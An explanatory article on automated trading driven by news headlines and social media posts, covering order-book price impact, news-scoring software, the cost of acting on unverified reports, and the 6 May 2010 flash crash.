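# Automated trading on news headlines, and the risks of letting algorithms act on social media

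## Markets, automated traders and news feeds

In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, the American news agency, and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and many commentators blamed trading software that had acted on the post before anyone checked it. Borch (2016), in *High-frequency Trading, Algorithmic Finance, and the Flash Crash*, lists this "hack crash" among the cases that writers on automated markets often cite.

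Algorithmic trading is trading in which software decides whether, when or how to place orders. Under European Union law, as Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* explains, trading is algorithmic if a computer automatically determines some parameter of an order: whether to start it, its timing, price or quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting in fractions of a second and holds positions only briefly. Neither definition requires a program to process news or any other text, which causes a good deal of confusion about automated trading.

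### How an order book sets a price

An investor who wants to sell a share sends an order to a broker. According to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, the broker then routes the order to an exchange, an alternative trading system or a dealer who trades off the exchange. On an exchange, the order reaches the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at each price.

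Orders come in two basic types. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept, and it waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price. A market order has no set price and takes the best one available at that moment. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019) gives the standard terms for describing prices. The best bid is the highest price any waiting buyer offers, and the best ask is the lowest price any waiting seller asks. The spread is the gap between the two, and the mid price is their average.

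Here is an invented book for one company's shares.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $20.04 | | 600 |
| $20.03 | | 500 |
| $20.02 | | 300 |
| $20.00 | 300 | |
| $19.99 | 200 | |
| $19.97 | 400 | |
| $19.90 | 500 | |
| $19.50 | 1,000 | |

Suppose the best bid is $20.00, for 300 shares, and the best ask is $20.02, so the spread is two cents. If someone sends a market order to sell 200 shares, the whole order trades at $20.00. Bids for 100 shares remain at that price, so the best bid stays at $20.00.

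Now suppose the order is for 1,000 shares. The first 300 sell at $20.00, filling all the buy orders at that price. The next 200 sell at $19.99, the next 400 at $19.97, and the last 100 at $19.90. Traders say that such an order "walks the book". *Non-average price impact in order-driven markets* (2021) specifies that a sell order does this when it is larger than the volume waiting at the best bid.

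The seller receives $19,976, or about $19.98 a share, which is only $24 less than if every share had sold at $20.00. But the last trade, which sets the price everyone sees on screen, is at $19.90. The best bid has dropped ten cents, or half a percent, and the spread has widened from two cents to twelve, although nobody decided that the company was worth less. *Market Impact in a Latent Order Book* (2018) treats the meeting of waiting orders and aggressive ones as what produces a price. It follows that an order's size alone can move the price, whatever the reason for the order.

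Price impact is how far an order moves the price. It was zero for the 200 shares and ten cents for the 1,000. Price impact is roughly the inverse of liquidity, which is the ability to trade a given amount without moving the price much. If buy orders are spread evenly through the book at a density of *n* shares per cent of price, a market order to sell *q* shares lowers the best bid by roughly *q*/*n* cents, so doubling the density halves the fall. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* bases its model of price movement on the same relation, with a density that varies from price to price.

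Liquidity can also disappear without a trade. Limit orders add liquidity, while market orders and cancellations remove it, according to *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009). Suppose the buyers at $19.99 and $19.97 cancel just before the 1,000-share order arrives. The order then sells 300 shares at $20.00, 500 at $19.90 and the last 200 at $19.50. It moves the price by fifty cents instead of ten because traders withdrew bids for 600 shares.

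In real order books, unlike this one, new orders arrive to fill the gap and some of the price impact fades. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* describes a family of models with one function for the immediate jump and another for its decay. Orders that never trade can also move prices. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a review of the research, reports a finding that a market order moves prices on average about four times as much as a limit order of the same size. A large visible offer to sell gives other traders information, so many traders hide the true size of their offers.

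The buyers waiting at $20.00 often include a market maker, a trader who continuously quotes one price to buy and another to sell. If a single firm had placed both the bid for 300 shares at $20.00 and the offer of 300 at $20.02, it could buy 300 shares from a seller and then sell them to a buyer, earning two cents a share, or six dollars in total, with no shares left. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* classes this as a passive strategy that profits from the spread.

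Market makers risk buying shares just before the price falls. If bad news is true and the share is on its way to $19.00, everyone who has seen the news will sell to the market maker at $20.00, and it will lose a dollar on each share. That is as much as it earns from fifty round trips at two cents. Cancelling its quotes costs the firm a few cents of missed business, so a market maker that sees signs of trouble has good reason to cancel before checking whether the trouble is real, even if it suspects a false alarm. This helps explain why, according to the SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), algorithmic trading has improved many measures of liquidity in normal conditions, while some types of it may make periods of unusual stress worse.

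### Three kinds of automation

Public discussion tends to run together three sorts of program that do quite different jobs.

An execution algorithm carries out a trading decision that a person has already made. If a pension fund sold two million shares in a single order, it would use up the highest bids and have to sell the rest at much lower prices. It therefore gives the order to software that splits it into small pieces and chooses when and where to sell each one, spreading the sales over minutes or hours so that new bids have time to arrive. European regulators count this as algorithmic trading. The TRADE, a trade publication, reported guidance that software that splits an order before execution falls within the legal definition.

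Sources disagree on whether algorithms that execute large orders also count as high-frequency trading (HFT). Gbenga Ibikunle, a finance professor at Edinburgh, writes in International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026) of "execution HFT algorithms", which work at the same speeds as the fastest traders and scatter pieces of a large order at random across trading platforms so that others cannot spot it. SEC staff say in their review (2014) that large-order algorithms should not be called HFT. The SEC staff's usage is more helpful here, because a pension fund selling a holding it may have had for years is doing something different from a trader who buys and sells the same share within a second.

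The second job is high-frequency market making. The program does what the market maker in the example did, but for thousands of securities at once, revising its quotes as orders arrive and prices move elsewhere. One large current example is XTX Markets, a London firm founded in 2015. According to Teleborsa's *XTX Markets balza in testa al trading bilaterale in Europa* (2026), it employs a little over 250 people, trades more than $250 billion a day and uses machine learning to forecast prices across shares, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies. In 2025 it traded €177 billion of European shares directly with clients, 50% more than the year before. The daily volume of these trades first passed €1 billion that April, when US tariffs shocked the markets.

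The remaining kind trades on the content of news. It takes in a headline, an article or a post, estimates whether the text is good or bad for some asset, and buys or sells accordingly. An execution algorithm or a market-making program mostly responds to facts about the market itself, such as the 300 shares wanted at $20.00. Those facts can mislead, since a trader may post an order without intending it to trade, but the order exists and someone can sell to it. A headline, by contrast, is a claim about the outside world that may be false.

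Actual firms don't divide so clearly into those that process text and those that don't. Ibikunle describes high-frequency systems in general as drawing on social media posts, chatroom messages, news articles and broadcasts, satellite data and weather updates, alongside prices and volumes. A market maker may therefore process text too, perhaps only to decide when to withdraw its quotes. Even execution software may do so. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* lists the analysis of unstructured data among the recent and potential ways for such programs to judge how much liquidity is available.

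A program can act on a false post without reading it. Suppose that a news-trading program sells 1,000 shares on a fabricated headline, and the best bid falls from $20.00 to $19.90. A market-making program that processes no text responds to the fall by lowering or cancelling its own bids. An execution algorithm that was already selling shares for a pension fund now has fewer buyers, so its next sale moves the price further than it would have a minute earlier. Both programs have responded indirectly to the headline, and neither can check it.

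### How much trading is automated

The most useful recent official estimate is in the same report, where the IMF put algorithmic trading at about 70% of US equities trading and more than half of US futures trading, with lower shares in other regions. These figures cover all three kinds of program, so they don't measure how much trading responds to headlines.

Other figures seem to contradict it, mostly because they count different things. When the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, studied high-frequency trading in 100 European stocks in May 2013, its estimates ranged from 24% to 43% of the value traded, depending on the method, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). WatersTechnology's *Esma Examines HFT, CSDs in Risk Report*, also covering an ESMA study of 100 stocks, gives around 60% of orders but only 22% of value. Such a gap is to be expected from firms that post and cancel quotes all day and trade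 on few of them. Investors' own trading desks told the consultancy Crisil Coalition Greenwich that they execute about 35% of their volume through algorithms, but that survey leaves out the market makers on the other side of their trades, so it is a poor guide to the market as a whole.

Not all trading passes through an order book like the one shown above. In October 2026, only 27% of UK share trading by value did, according to figures from the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator (Jakubowski, *FCA*, 2026). Much of the rest takes place directly between clients and dealers such as XTX. Such bilateral trading accounted for 40% of European share volumes in 2025, according to Teleborsa. Dealers generally base their prices on those in the public order books, so a sudden price move there affects their clients too.

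Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of trading that news or social media drives. One reason is that the public record of an order shows its price, quantity and side, but not whether a headline, a price movement or a client's instruction prompted it. The legal categories do not help either. EU law classifies trading by how software set the order's parameters, and CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that the regulator distinguishes strategies by their objective, such as market making, arbitrage or execution optimisation. A firm could use news as an input for any of these three.

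Trading firms know what their programs read, but they have strong commercial reasons not to disclose it. The IMF found little readily available data on artificial intelligence in capital markets, so its staff relied on interviews, patent filings and job advertisements. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) recommends that regulators require trading firms and other financial companies outside the banking system to identify themselves and disclose information relevant to their use of AI. This suggests that supervisors do not already have all of this information.

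Better disclosure would only partly solve a further problem, which is that news may be just one of several reasons for a trade. The IMF's staff found that firms more often used sophisticated AI to generate a signal than to trade autonomously. The signal went into an existing system with other inputs, and a human trader might make the final decision. If a text score contributes a tenth of the case for a purchase, it is unclear whether the purchase should count as driven by news. Trading firms on the Euronext exchange told the Dutch markets authority that they used machine learning in 80 to 100% of their trading algorithms, but this does not show how many of those algorithms use news, because a program can learn from prices alone. These findings date from 2024 or earlier, and the balance may have shifted since. ESMA (2026) cited the "extended use" of artificial intelligence in algorithmic trading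 when it issued new guidance to supervisors in February 2026, but gave no figure.

The amount of money that automated traders would move in response to a false headline is unknown. The market effects of software acting on unchecked public reports are easier to study, because exchanges record the time and price of every trade, and investigators can compare those records with the minute a post appeared.

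It is harder to say what would happen if a government's software did the same with a post about a bomb or a troop movement, and alerted the police, a border force or an army. As in the market case, a program would be turning an unverified public claim into a reason to act quickly, but the consequences of a mistake could be very different. An armed raid on the wrong house cannot be undone, whereas the seller who dumped 1,000 shares on a fabricated headline can buy them back once the denial comes out. If the offers in the example are still standing, buying them back costs $20,029, for a total loss of $53 on a holding worth about $20,000.

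## How software turns a headline into an order

Suppose that Marlow Motors, an invented carmaker, has found a fault in its brakes, and at 10:00 a news agency publishes the headline "Marlow confirms report of brake defect recall". A program that trades on news may have sold Marlow's shares before 10:00:01. In that second, software has to work out which company the headline is about, whether the story is new, whether it is bad for the shares, and whether to sell, without time to check with Marlow that there is a recall.

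### From source to order

A headline starts with a source, which may be a reporter, a company's press office, a government agency or a social media account. If the reporter misheard or an intruder is using the account, every later step can work correctly and the program will still trade on false information.

News agencies sell feeds of machine-readable news, in which headlines arrive with tags and scores so that software can act on them without a human reader. The tags typically give the time, the topic and the companies involved. A feed can mislead a program by putting a current timestamp on an old article, or by delivering a headline seconds before its correction.

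Next, software has to match the words to a company and an event. "Marlow" might be Marlow Motors or Marlow Bank, which is also fictional. If the software picks the bank, the program sells shares in a company that has nothing to do with the brake recall. The software also has to recognise that the event is a recall and that Marlow is the company carrying it out, rather than a supplier or rival that the article only mentions.

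The software then assigns scores for relevance, novelty and tone. The best-documented example is RavenPack, a company that sells such scores to traders. *First to "Read" the News* (Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) describes its service as it stood between 2009 and 2012. RavenPack's software processed every article on the Dow Jones Newswires and delivered its scores about 300 milliseconds after the article came out. Relevance ran from 0 to 100. A company scored 100 if the software recognised the type of event and the company had an important part in it, such as the buyer in a takeover. If the company's name was in the title but the software could not classify the event, the score fell between 90 and 100. A bank that only advised on the takeover scored about 20. RavenPack recommended that clients ignore scores below 90, and the paper's data support this advice, since prices showed no reaction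 to articles that scored lower.

A novelty score compares the article with earlier ones about the same company. Von Beschwitz and colleagues used a crude version in their research, discarding any article about a company that had already been in the news in the previous 15 minutes. Such a rule filters out a repeat of the Marlow story at 10:05, but not a six-year-old recall story that a website republishes this morning, which the program will treat as a second recall.

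RavenPack's tone scores also ran from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral. Denials are notoriously hard to score, because "Marlow denies report of brake defect recall" contains nearly the same words as the original headline but means the opposite. A program that scores the denial as negative will sell, even though the news is, if anything, good.

The trading rule turns the scores into a decision. A simple rule might be to sell if relevance is at least 90, no similar story has appeared in the past day and tone is below 35. The designer picks these numbers because they would have made money in the past, but they can stop working even if the scores are accurate.

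Finally, the program sends an order specifying the size and perhaps the worst acceptable price. Even a correct decision can lose money at this stage. If a faster program has already sold 1,000 shares and used up the bids at $20.00, the slower program sells at $19.90 or below, perhaps after the price has finished falling.

### The suppliers

Thomson Reuters and Dow Jones are the established sellers of machine-readable news. Their feeds supply the text and tags, and other companies, like RavenPack, add scores. Thomson Reuters has also produced its own tone scores with a neural network, which Heston and Sinha (2016), in *News versus Sentiment*, applied to more than 900,000 stories. An early press account, the Bend Bulletin's *Wall Street computers read the news, and trade on it*, described programs that interpreted news and traded on it, often without human intervention, and quoted an investor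 who called the competition an arms race.

Dataminr, a New York company, uses software to search public social media posts and other public sources for signs that something has just happened, such as an explosion or a factory fire, and sends clients an alert. Its clients include newsrooms and public authorities as well as traders. Alerts appeal to traders mainly because they may arrive before any news agency has a story, but in those first minutes there may be no reporting to compare the posts with.

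The most recent addition, Truth API, sells posts directly from Truth Social, the platform on which they appear. Truth Social belongs to Trump Media & Technology Group, which President Donald Trump founded. A trust that manages his investments holds about 41% of the company's shares. Trump Media announced the feed on 16 July 2026 (Tromans, 2026, *Truth API*). It carries posts from the site's ten most influential accounts, including Trump's, and an archive going back to 2022. Dawn's *Truth Social to sell trading firms 'fastest' access to Trump's posts* reports that the company designed the feed for customers who lose most when news reaches them late, such as algorithmic trading firms. The company said firms had until then relied on people watching the site, but its spokesperson also complained that firms had been scraping posts for months in breach of its terms.

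The Los Angeles Times' *Trump stands to profit off policy announcements by selling access* (2026) reported that the service began selling the posts on the first weekend of August. More than ten customers had signed up by 12 August, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Nearly a dozen firms are already paying up to $100,000 per month*. In November, CNA's *Trump Media swings to quarterly profit; Truth API boosts revenue*, a Reuters report, named the data provider Bloomberg and the trading firms Susquehanna and Jump Trading as customers, at prices between $60,000 and $100,000 a month. Those names and prices are less certain than the launch. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump Media posts USD 410 million profit on crypto upswing* (2026) notes that they come from unnamed insiders and that none of the three firms commented.

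Trump Media's accounts are roughly consistent with the reported figures. Truth API and a streaming service, Truth+, together added $1.8 million in subscription revenue in the quarter to the end of September, though the company doesn't say how much came from each. Ten customers paying for August and September would bring in $1.2 million at the lower price and $2 million at the higher one.

According to The Insider's *Компания Трампа начала продавать трейдерам ускоренный доступ к его постам*, Trump Media says that posts reach paying clients and the public at the same moment, so the common description of the feed as "early access" is a little misleading. The clients' advantage is that their computers receive the text directly and can analyse it and trade in a fraction of a second, while an ordinary user is still waiting for a notification or refreshing the page.

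Lawyers disagree about whether selling this advantage is legal. Robert Frenchman, who has defended clients in federal trading investigations, told Dawn that a platform can offer tiers of access without breaking securities law. Renée Jones, a former senior official at the SEC, told NPR's *For sale* (2026) that the service appears to violate insider trading law. Demand is also uncertain. Joe Saluzzi of Themis Trading estimated in the Los Angeles Times that about 100 high-frequency firms might pay, while an anonymous Wall Street executive told NPR that he and his friends in finance would avoid it.

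A direct feed removes one source of error for a program that trades on posts, because the client can be confident that a post came from the real account and not from an imitation or a doctored screenshot. The feed cannot show who typed the post or whether the government will carry out the policy in it.

### How software scores tone

People scored news for investors long before computers could. Alfred Cowles read *Wall Street Journal* editorials to predict share prices, and published the results in 1933. The first widely used automatic method was the word list, in which a researcher marks some words as positive and others as negative, and a program counts them. One simple score subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive words and divides the result by the length of the text.

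If a word list counts "denies", "defect" and "recall" as negative, the original Marlow headline has two negative words out of seven and scores −2/7, or −0.29. The denial has three out of seven and scores −0.43, so it counts as worse news than the recall itself.

A trained classifier learns the weights from examples instead. Someone collects thousands of past headlines and labels each as good or bad news (or uses the price move that followed as the label), and an algorithm finds the word weights that best reproduce the labels. Suppose it gives "recall" 1.4, "defect" 1.1, "confirms" 0.5, "denies" −2.0, and every other word zero. The program adds the weights to get a total *z* and converts it into a probability of bad news with the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*). The original headline gets *z* = 3.0, or 95%. The denial gets 0.5, or 62%, which is correctly lower than the original's. But the classifier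 has only one weight for "denies", so it also counts the word as good news in "Regulator denies Marlow licence". That headline gets −2.0, or a 12% chance of bad news, and the program might buy. More elaborate classifiers use phrases or neural networks and make fewer such mistakes.

Language models made another method practical, which is to represent a text as an embedding, a list of numbers built so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The model looks at each word in context, so "denies" affects the numbers differently when a company denies a fault than when a regulator denies a licence. *The Inefficient Pricing of News* (Didisheim, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that gives each piece of a text 4,096 numbers, then averages them over the whole article. An ordinary regression relates the averages to later returns.

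In a simplified example, an embedding has only two numbers. The first is high when a text concerns product faults. The second is high when the text says something bad has happened to the company, and negative when it denies this. The original headline might be (0.9, 0.8), the denial (0.9, −0.7) and the licence headline (0.0, 0.7). The regression's predicted return, in percent, might be −0.5 times the first number minus 2.0 times the second.

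| Headline | Word list score | Classifier's probability of bad news | Return predicted from embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow confirms report of brake defect recall | −0.29 | 95% | −2.05% |
| Marlow denies report of brake defect recall | −0.43 | 62% | +0.95% |
| Regulator denies Marlow licence | −0.25 | 12% | −1.40% |

Didisheim and colleagues explain that in real embeddings, each number mixes many concepts and each concept is spread over many numbers, so nobody can tell what a single number stands for. To get something readable, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands each article's list to 131,000 numbers, most of them zero. They examine 5,000 that matter for finance, with labels such as "EPS guidance" or "food product recalls".

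Advisor Perspectives (2026) credits Lopez-Lira and Tang with showing in 2023 that language models interpret financial news significantly better than word lists do. Some trading systems now also have a language model reason about the text and choose the trade. But interpreting a headline more accurately does not show whether it is true. If somebody invents the Marlow recall and writes the headline in an agency's usual style, its embedding will be the same as a real headline's, and a more accurate model will produce a sell order with higher confidence.

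### How fast prices react, and what errors do

The effect of news-scoring software on prices is hard to measure, because a share falls after bad news whether or not any program scored the article. Von Beschwitz and colleagues got round this by using RavenPack's mistakes. RavenPack launched its service in April 2009, released revised versions in 2011 and 2012, and ran each version over articles going back to 2004. The researchers took the newest version as the best guide to which articles concerned a company, and the older versions as a record of what traders had received at the time. Where the versions disagreed, traders had probably received an inaccurate score.

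Some articles that deserved low relevance were wrongly marked as highly relevant. Prices at first moved about as much after these articles as after properly relevant ones. The move began to reverse after roughly 30 seconds, about how long a quick human trader needs to take in an article, and most of it had gone after two minutes. The authors compare the pattern to a miniature flash crash. The initial overreaction is statistically significant. The reversal is about the same size in their regression but isn't significant, which they attribute to the small number of such articles. The evidence that errors move prices is therefore firmer than the evidence on how completely prices recover. The abstract of the journal version (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2020) describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected.

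To measure speed, the researchers used the opposite mistake, in which RavenPack marked relevant articles as unimportant. They compared these articles with relevant ones that it had scored correctly, across 321,912 article-company pairings from April 2009 to September 2012. They measured how much of the price movement over two minutes took place in the first five seconds, when a computer could have acted but a person could hardly have finished reading. That share was 1.3 percentage points higher for the correctly scored articles, a difference equal to about 10% of the average share. Trading volume also shifted towards the first five seconds, and the price tended to move in the direction of RavenPack's tone score.

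Before the 2009 launch there was no such difference between the two groups of articles, which is strong evidence that the scores caused the later difference. Prices also reacted faster overall after the launch. For articles that every version marked as relevant, the share of the two-minute price move that came within the first ten seconds rose from 28.4% before the launch to 35.7% after it, though other changes in high-speed trading could account for that rise.

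Faster trading on news reduced liquidity. In the five seconds after an article that RavenPack had correctly marked as relevant, the spread widened more than after the articles it had missed, as one would expect if market makers suspected that someone else had read the news first. Traders also seem to have tracked how accurate the scores were. In industries where RavenPack's tone scores had predicted price moves well, the effect of a score on the next five seconds was much larger, and an increase of one standard deviation in past accuracy nearly doubled it. Tracking accuracy might give some protection against a supplier that is often wrong, but it would do little against a rare false story from a source with an excellent record.

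These data are old and cover only one supplier. The authors think that the total effect of news-reading software was probably much larger than they could measure, since other companies sold scores and some trading firms wrote their own programs. The articles that RavenPack misjudged were also real, and anyone who read one could see that it had little to do with the company. Readers can't spot a competent fabrication that way, so somebody has to contact the company or wait for a denial, and there is no reason to expect that to take only 30 seconds.

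### Why full pricing can take months

Even when prices react to an article within seconds, Didisheim and colleagues find that the news is often still not fully reflected in prices hours later. They took about 6.7 million Reuters articles from 1996 to 2022, each about a single American company, and averaged the articles' embeddings for each company in each month.

Much of what a newspaper prints about a company is predictable. A drug company will have articles about clinical trials, and a company with heavy debts will have articles about its credit rating. The authors therefore split each company's monthly embedding into two parts:

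*embedding* = *what the company's characteristics predict* + *the remainder*

Using 132 company characteristics, such as size, profitability and recent returns, plus the company's industry, researchers could predict about 10% of the variation in the embeddings. This predictable part was of little use for forecasting returns, but the remainder, which they call "pure news", was very useful.

To test how well pure news predicts returns, researchers built a portfolio that each month bought some shares and bet against others, using weights fitted only to earlier months. It returned about 30% a year before trading costs, with a volatility of 10%. Investors summarise such results with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility. Swedroe describes a ratio of 1.0 as very good in *The Stock Market Doesn’t Know How to Read the News*. The news portfolio's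 ratio was 3.1, compared with 1.4 for the best of 132 known patterns. Delaying trading by a month removed about half of the predictive power, but the rest remained statistically significant for at least a year and a half.

The language model may have benefited from hindsight, since a model trained on text from 2023 may know which companies went bankrupt in 2008. When the test was repeated with a smaller model trained only on the text available at each date, the ratio fell to 1.63. A model of the same design trained on all the text up to 2022 did no better, at 1.61, so hindsight probably doesn't explain the result. But the gap between 1.6 and 3.1 shows how much depends on the choice of model. Trading costs also matter, because the basic portfolio replaces about three-quarters of its holdings every month. At an assumed cost of 0.1% of each dollar traded, a version that averages the news over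 six months still beats the known patterns. The study is a working paper, and one of its authors, Bryan Kelly, also works for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods.

Prices underreact to a topic if they keep drifting the way they first moved, and overreact if they turn back. Articles with many negative words or many numbers tended to go with underreaction. Vague wording and heavy coverage on the same day tended to go with overreaction, which may be relevant to posts that spread widely before anyone knows the details. These tendencies are weak, and all four properties together account for about 4% of the differences between topics.

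The findings of fast and slow pricing are compatible because the two studies measure different periods. Suppose the recall eventually takes 5% off Marlow's share price. The price falls 3% in the first two minutes, including 0.9 points in the first ten seconds, and the other 2% over the next eighteen months. Von Beschwitz and colleagues would compare the ten seconds with the two minutes and report that 30% of the reaction was almost immediate. Didisheim and colleagues, who use each article only at the end of its month, would find that the price did not yet fully reflect the news.

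Nobody collects the remaining 2% because it is hard to detect in a single company. Over eighteen months, Marlow's shares will rise and fall by far more than that for reasons unconnected with brakes. The effect becomes reliable only when an investor spreads the bet over many companies. When Didisheim and colleagues limited their portfolio to 300 randomly chosen companies, the Sharpe ratio was 0.5, compared with 3.1 for 2,500 companies. A program that holds shares for ten seconds would also sell too early to benefit.

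The content of the news matters too. According to a Bocconi University account of research on company disclosures, investors respond first to the overall tone and take in more complicated information gradually. Heston and Sinha also found that prices rose quickly after positive stories but responded slowly to negative ones, with much of the delayed response coming around the company's next earnings announcement. In their data, one day's news predicted returns for only a day or two, but a week's combined news predicted them for a quarter.

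The simple part of the reaction seems to have become faster. *Time Variation in the News–Returns Relationship* reports that for large American companies, the underreaction left for the next day was about half as large in 2015–2018 as in 1996–2000. Computers taking over the easy trades could explain this, though the finding doesn't prove that they did. Even then, the slower effect would remain, because counting negative words is much easier than working out how a recall will affect a carmaker's costs, lawsuits and sales next year.

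### When acting on a doubtful report pays

A program that waits for confirmation will avoid trading on most false reports, but it will act on true ones only after the price has moved. Waiting is worthwhile if the losses it avoids are greater than the profits it misses.

Let *p* be the probability that the report is true. Suppose that trading at once gains *G* if it is true and loses *L* if it is false. The expected result of trading is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and this is above zero when

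*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

The action threshold is how likely a report must be to be true before trading on it has a better expected result than not trading. If trading on a true report gains 0.6% and trading on a false one loses 0.4%, the threshold is 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4), or 40%.

Doing nothing isn't the only alternative, since the trader could wait for confirmation and then trade if the report turns out to be true. Call the gain that remains after waiting *g*. Waiting loses nothing on false reports, so its expected result is *pg*. Acting at once beats waiting when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *pg*, which rearranges to

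*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L* − *g*).

If the price has nearly finished moving by the time confirmation arrives, *g* might be only 0.05%. The threshold is then 0.4/0.95, or about 42%, so the option to wait raises it by only two percentage points.

A trader can therefore act rationally on a report that it thinks is probably false. Suppose it thinks the Marlow headline has a 45% chance of being true. Selling $1 million of shares immediately gains $6,000 if the headline is true and loses $4,000 if it is false, for an average profit of $500, compared with $225 for waiting. The trader will lose money on most such trades, but a firm that makes thousands of them can expect to profit overall.

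The probability also has to account for the software misreading the headline. If the source has a 50% chance of being right and the software interprets 90% of such headlines correctly, the chance that both are right is 45%, provided the two kinds of error are independent. A more accurate text model would raise this figure and lead the program to act on less reliable sources than before.

The threshold depends heavily on what other traders do. If they were slower, and a gain of 0.3% remained after confirmation, the threshold would be 0.4/0.7, or 57%, and the trader in the example would wait. Every firm that speeds up reduces the gain left for the others after confirmation, which gives them a reason to act on weaker evidence, even if they would all prefer that everybody checked first.

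*L* can also change. A trader who sells in the first second may be able to buy back a few seconds later at a lower price, because slower programs have sold in the meantime. A false report then produces a profit, which makes *L* negative, and the trader has no financial reason to care whether the report is true. The misdirected price moves that von Beschwitz and colleagues measured lasted long enough for this, but they were small and may have been less than the cost of buying and selling.

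More often, crowding makes a false report more costly. If fifty programs subscribe to the same feed and use similar scores, they will sell Marlow at almost the same time, and the later ones will get poor prices. They will then compete to buy the shares back when the denial appears. If this raises *L* from 0.4% to 0.9%, the threshold rises to about 62%. But a program has to estimate *L* before it trades, without knowing how many others are about to make the same trade. *L* also excludes other investors' losses, such as those of a pension fund whose execution algorithm happened to be selling Marlow shares at 10:00 and got the lowest price.

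## How a burst of orders becomes a flash crash

If fifty programs sell Marlow Motors on the same headline, their orders use up the bids and the price falls. Normally the fall stops once they finish selling. A flash crash is a steep price fall that largely reverses within minutes. It happens when falling prices bring out more sellers and drive away buyers, so the price drops much further than the first orders alone would have pushed it.

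### How a fall feeds on itself

Some of the extra selling comes from stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Many investors use them to limit their losses. In the invented order book from earlier, a sale of 1,000 shares lowered the best bid from $20.00 to $19.90, leaving buyers for 400 shares at $19.90 and 1,000 at $19.50. If another investor has a stop order for 600 shares at $19.95, the fall triggers it, and the first 400 shares sell at $19.90 and the other 200 at $19.50. This lowers the best bid by 40 cents, compared with 10 cents for the larger original sale.

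Risk limits have a similar effect. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own money, has borrowed $80 million, and owns $100 million of shares. Its rules allow it to hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $99 million and the fund's own money is down to $19 million, so it may hold only $95 million of shares. It has to sell $4 million of them, whatever it thinks they are worth.

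Market makers can slow the fall by buying, but each limits how much it will hold. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, draws on a theoretical model by Huang and Wang that explains why these limits are too low for a rare surge of selling. Being ready to trade all day costs money, so market makers keep only a modest capacity to take on risk. When a very large sale arrives, they will buy more only at a price low enough to compensate them, so a market in the model can crash without any bad news.

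A simple formula shows how these effects add up. Suppose an initial sale lowers the price by *D*, and each 1% fall triggers selling that lowers it by a further *f*%. The first fall causes a second one of *fD*, which causes a third of *f*²*D*, and so on. If *f* is below 1, the total is

*D* + *fD* + *f*²*D* + … = *D*/(1 − *f*).

If *D* is 1%, the price falls by 2% in total when *f* is 0.5, and by 10% when *f* is 0.9. When *f* is 1 or more, every fall causes another at least as large, and the price keeps falling until new buyers arrive. The table counts the initial fall as the first step.

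| *f* | Fall after 5 steps | Fall after 20 steps | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 8.8% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 5.0% | 20% | no limit |
| 1.1 | 6.1% | 57% | no limit |

*f* is the amount of selling that a 1% fall triggers, multiplied by the price impact of each unit sold. Suppose the fund above is the only forced seller, and selling $4 million of shares lowers the price by 0.45%. Then *f* is 0.45, and an initial fall of 1% grows to 1.8%. If half the buyers withdraw, the same $4 million lowers the price by about 0.9%, and the total fall is 10%. Halving liquidity makes the crash more than five times as large, even though the fund still sells the same amount for each 1% fall.

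The model treats *f* as constant, but *f* can rise suddenly because stop orders cluster at particular prices and market makers tend to withdraw as the fall continues. *f* can also decrease when low prices attract bargain hunters. The model doesn't specify how long a step lasts, so twenty steps could take a second or a week. It also covers only one market and can't produce a recovery. In a real market, if the first 1% drop reflected true bad news, that part would probably remain after the rest had reversed.

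### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

The best-documented flash crash took place in American markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets. It centres on the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies, or about $55,000 that afternoon. Investors use the E-mini, which trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall in it.

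Markets were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., the value of the buy orders waiting in the E-mini's order book had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. *Flash Crash report released* (Can Turtles Fly, 2010) reprints the summary of the staff findings and New York Times coverage, which says officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In a similar sale within the previous year, it had combined manual trading with algorithms that accounted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

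The rule was based on the assumption that higher volume meant the market could absorb more selling, which is reasonable on a quiet day. But if high-frequency traders passed 10,000 contracts back and forth among themselves in one minute, a program following the rule would sell 900 more in the next minute, even though no new investor wanted to keep them. This feedback through volume is in addition to the feedback through price in the formula.

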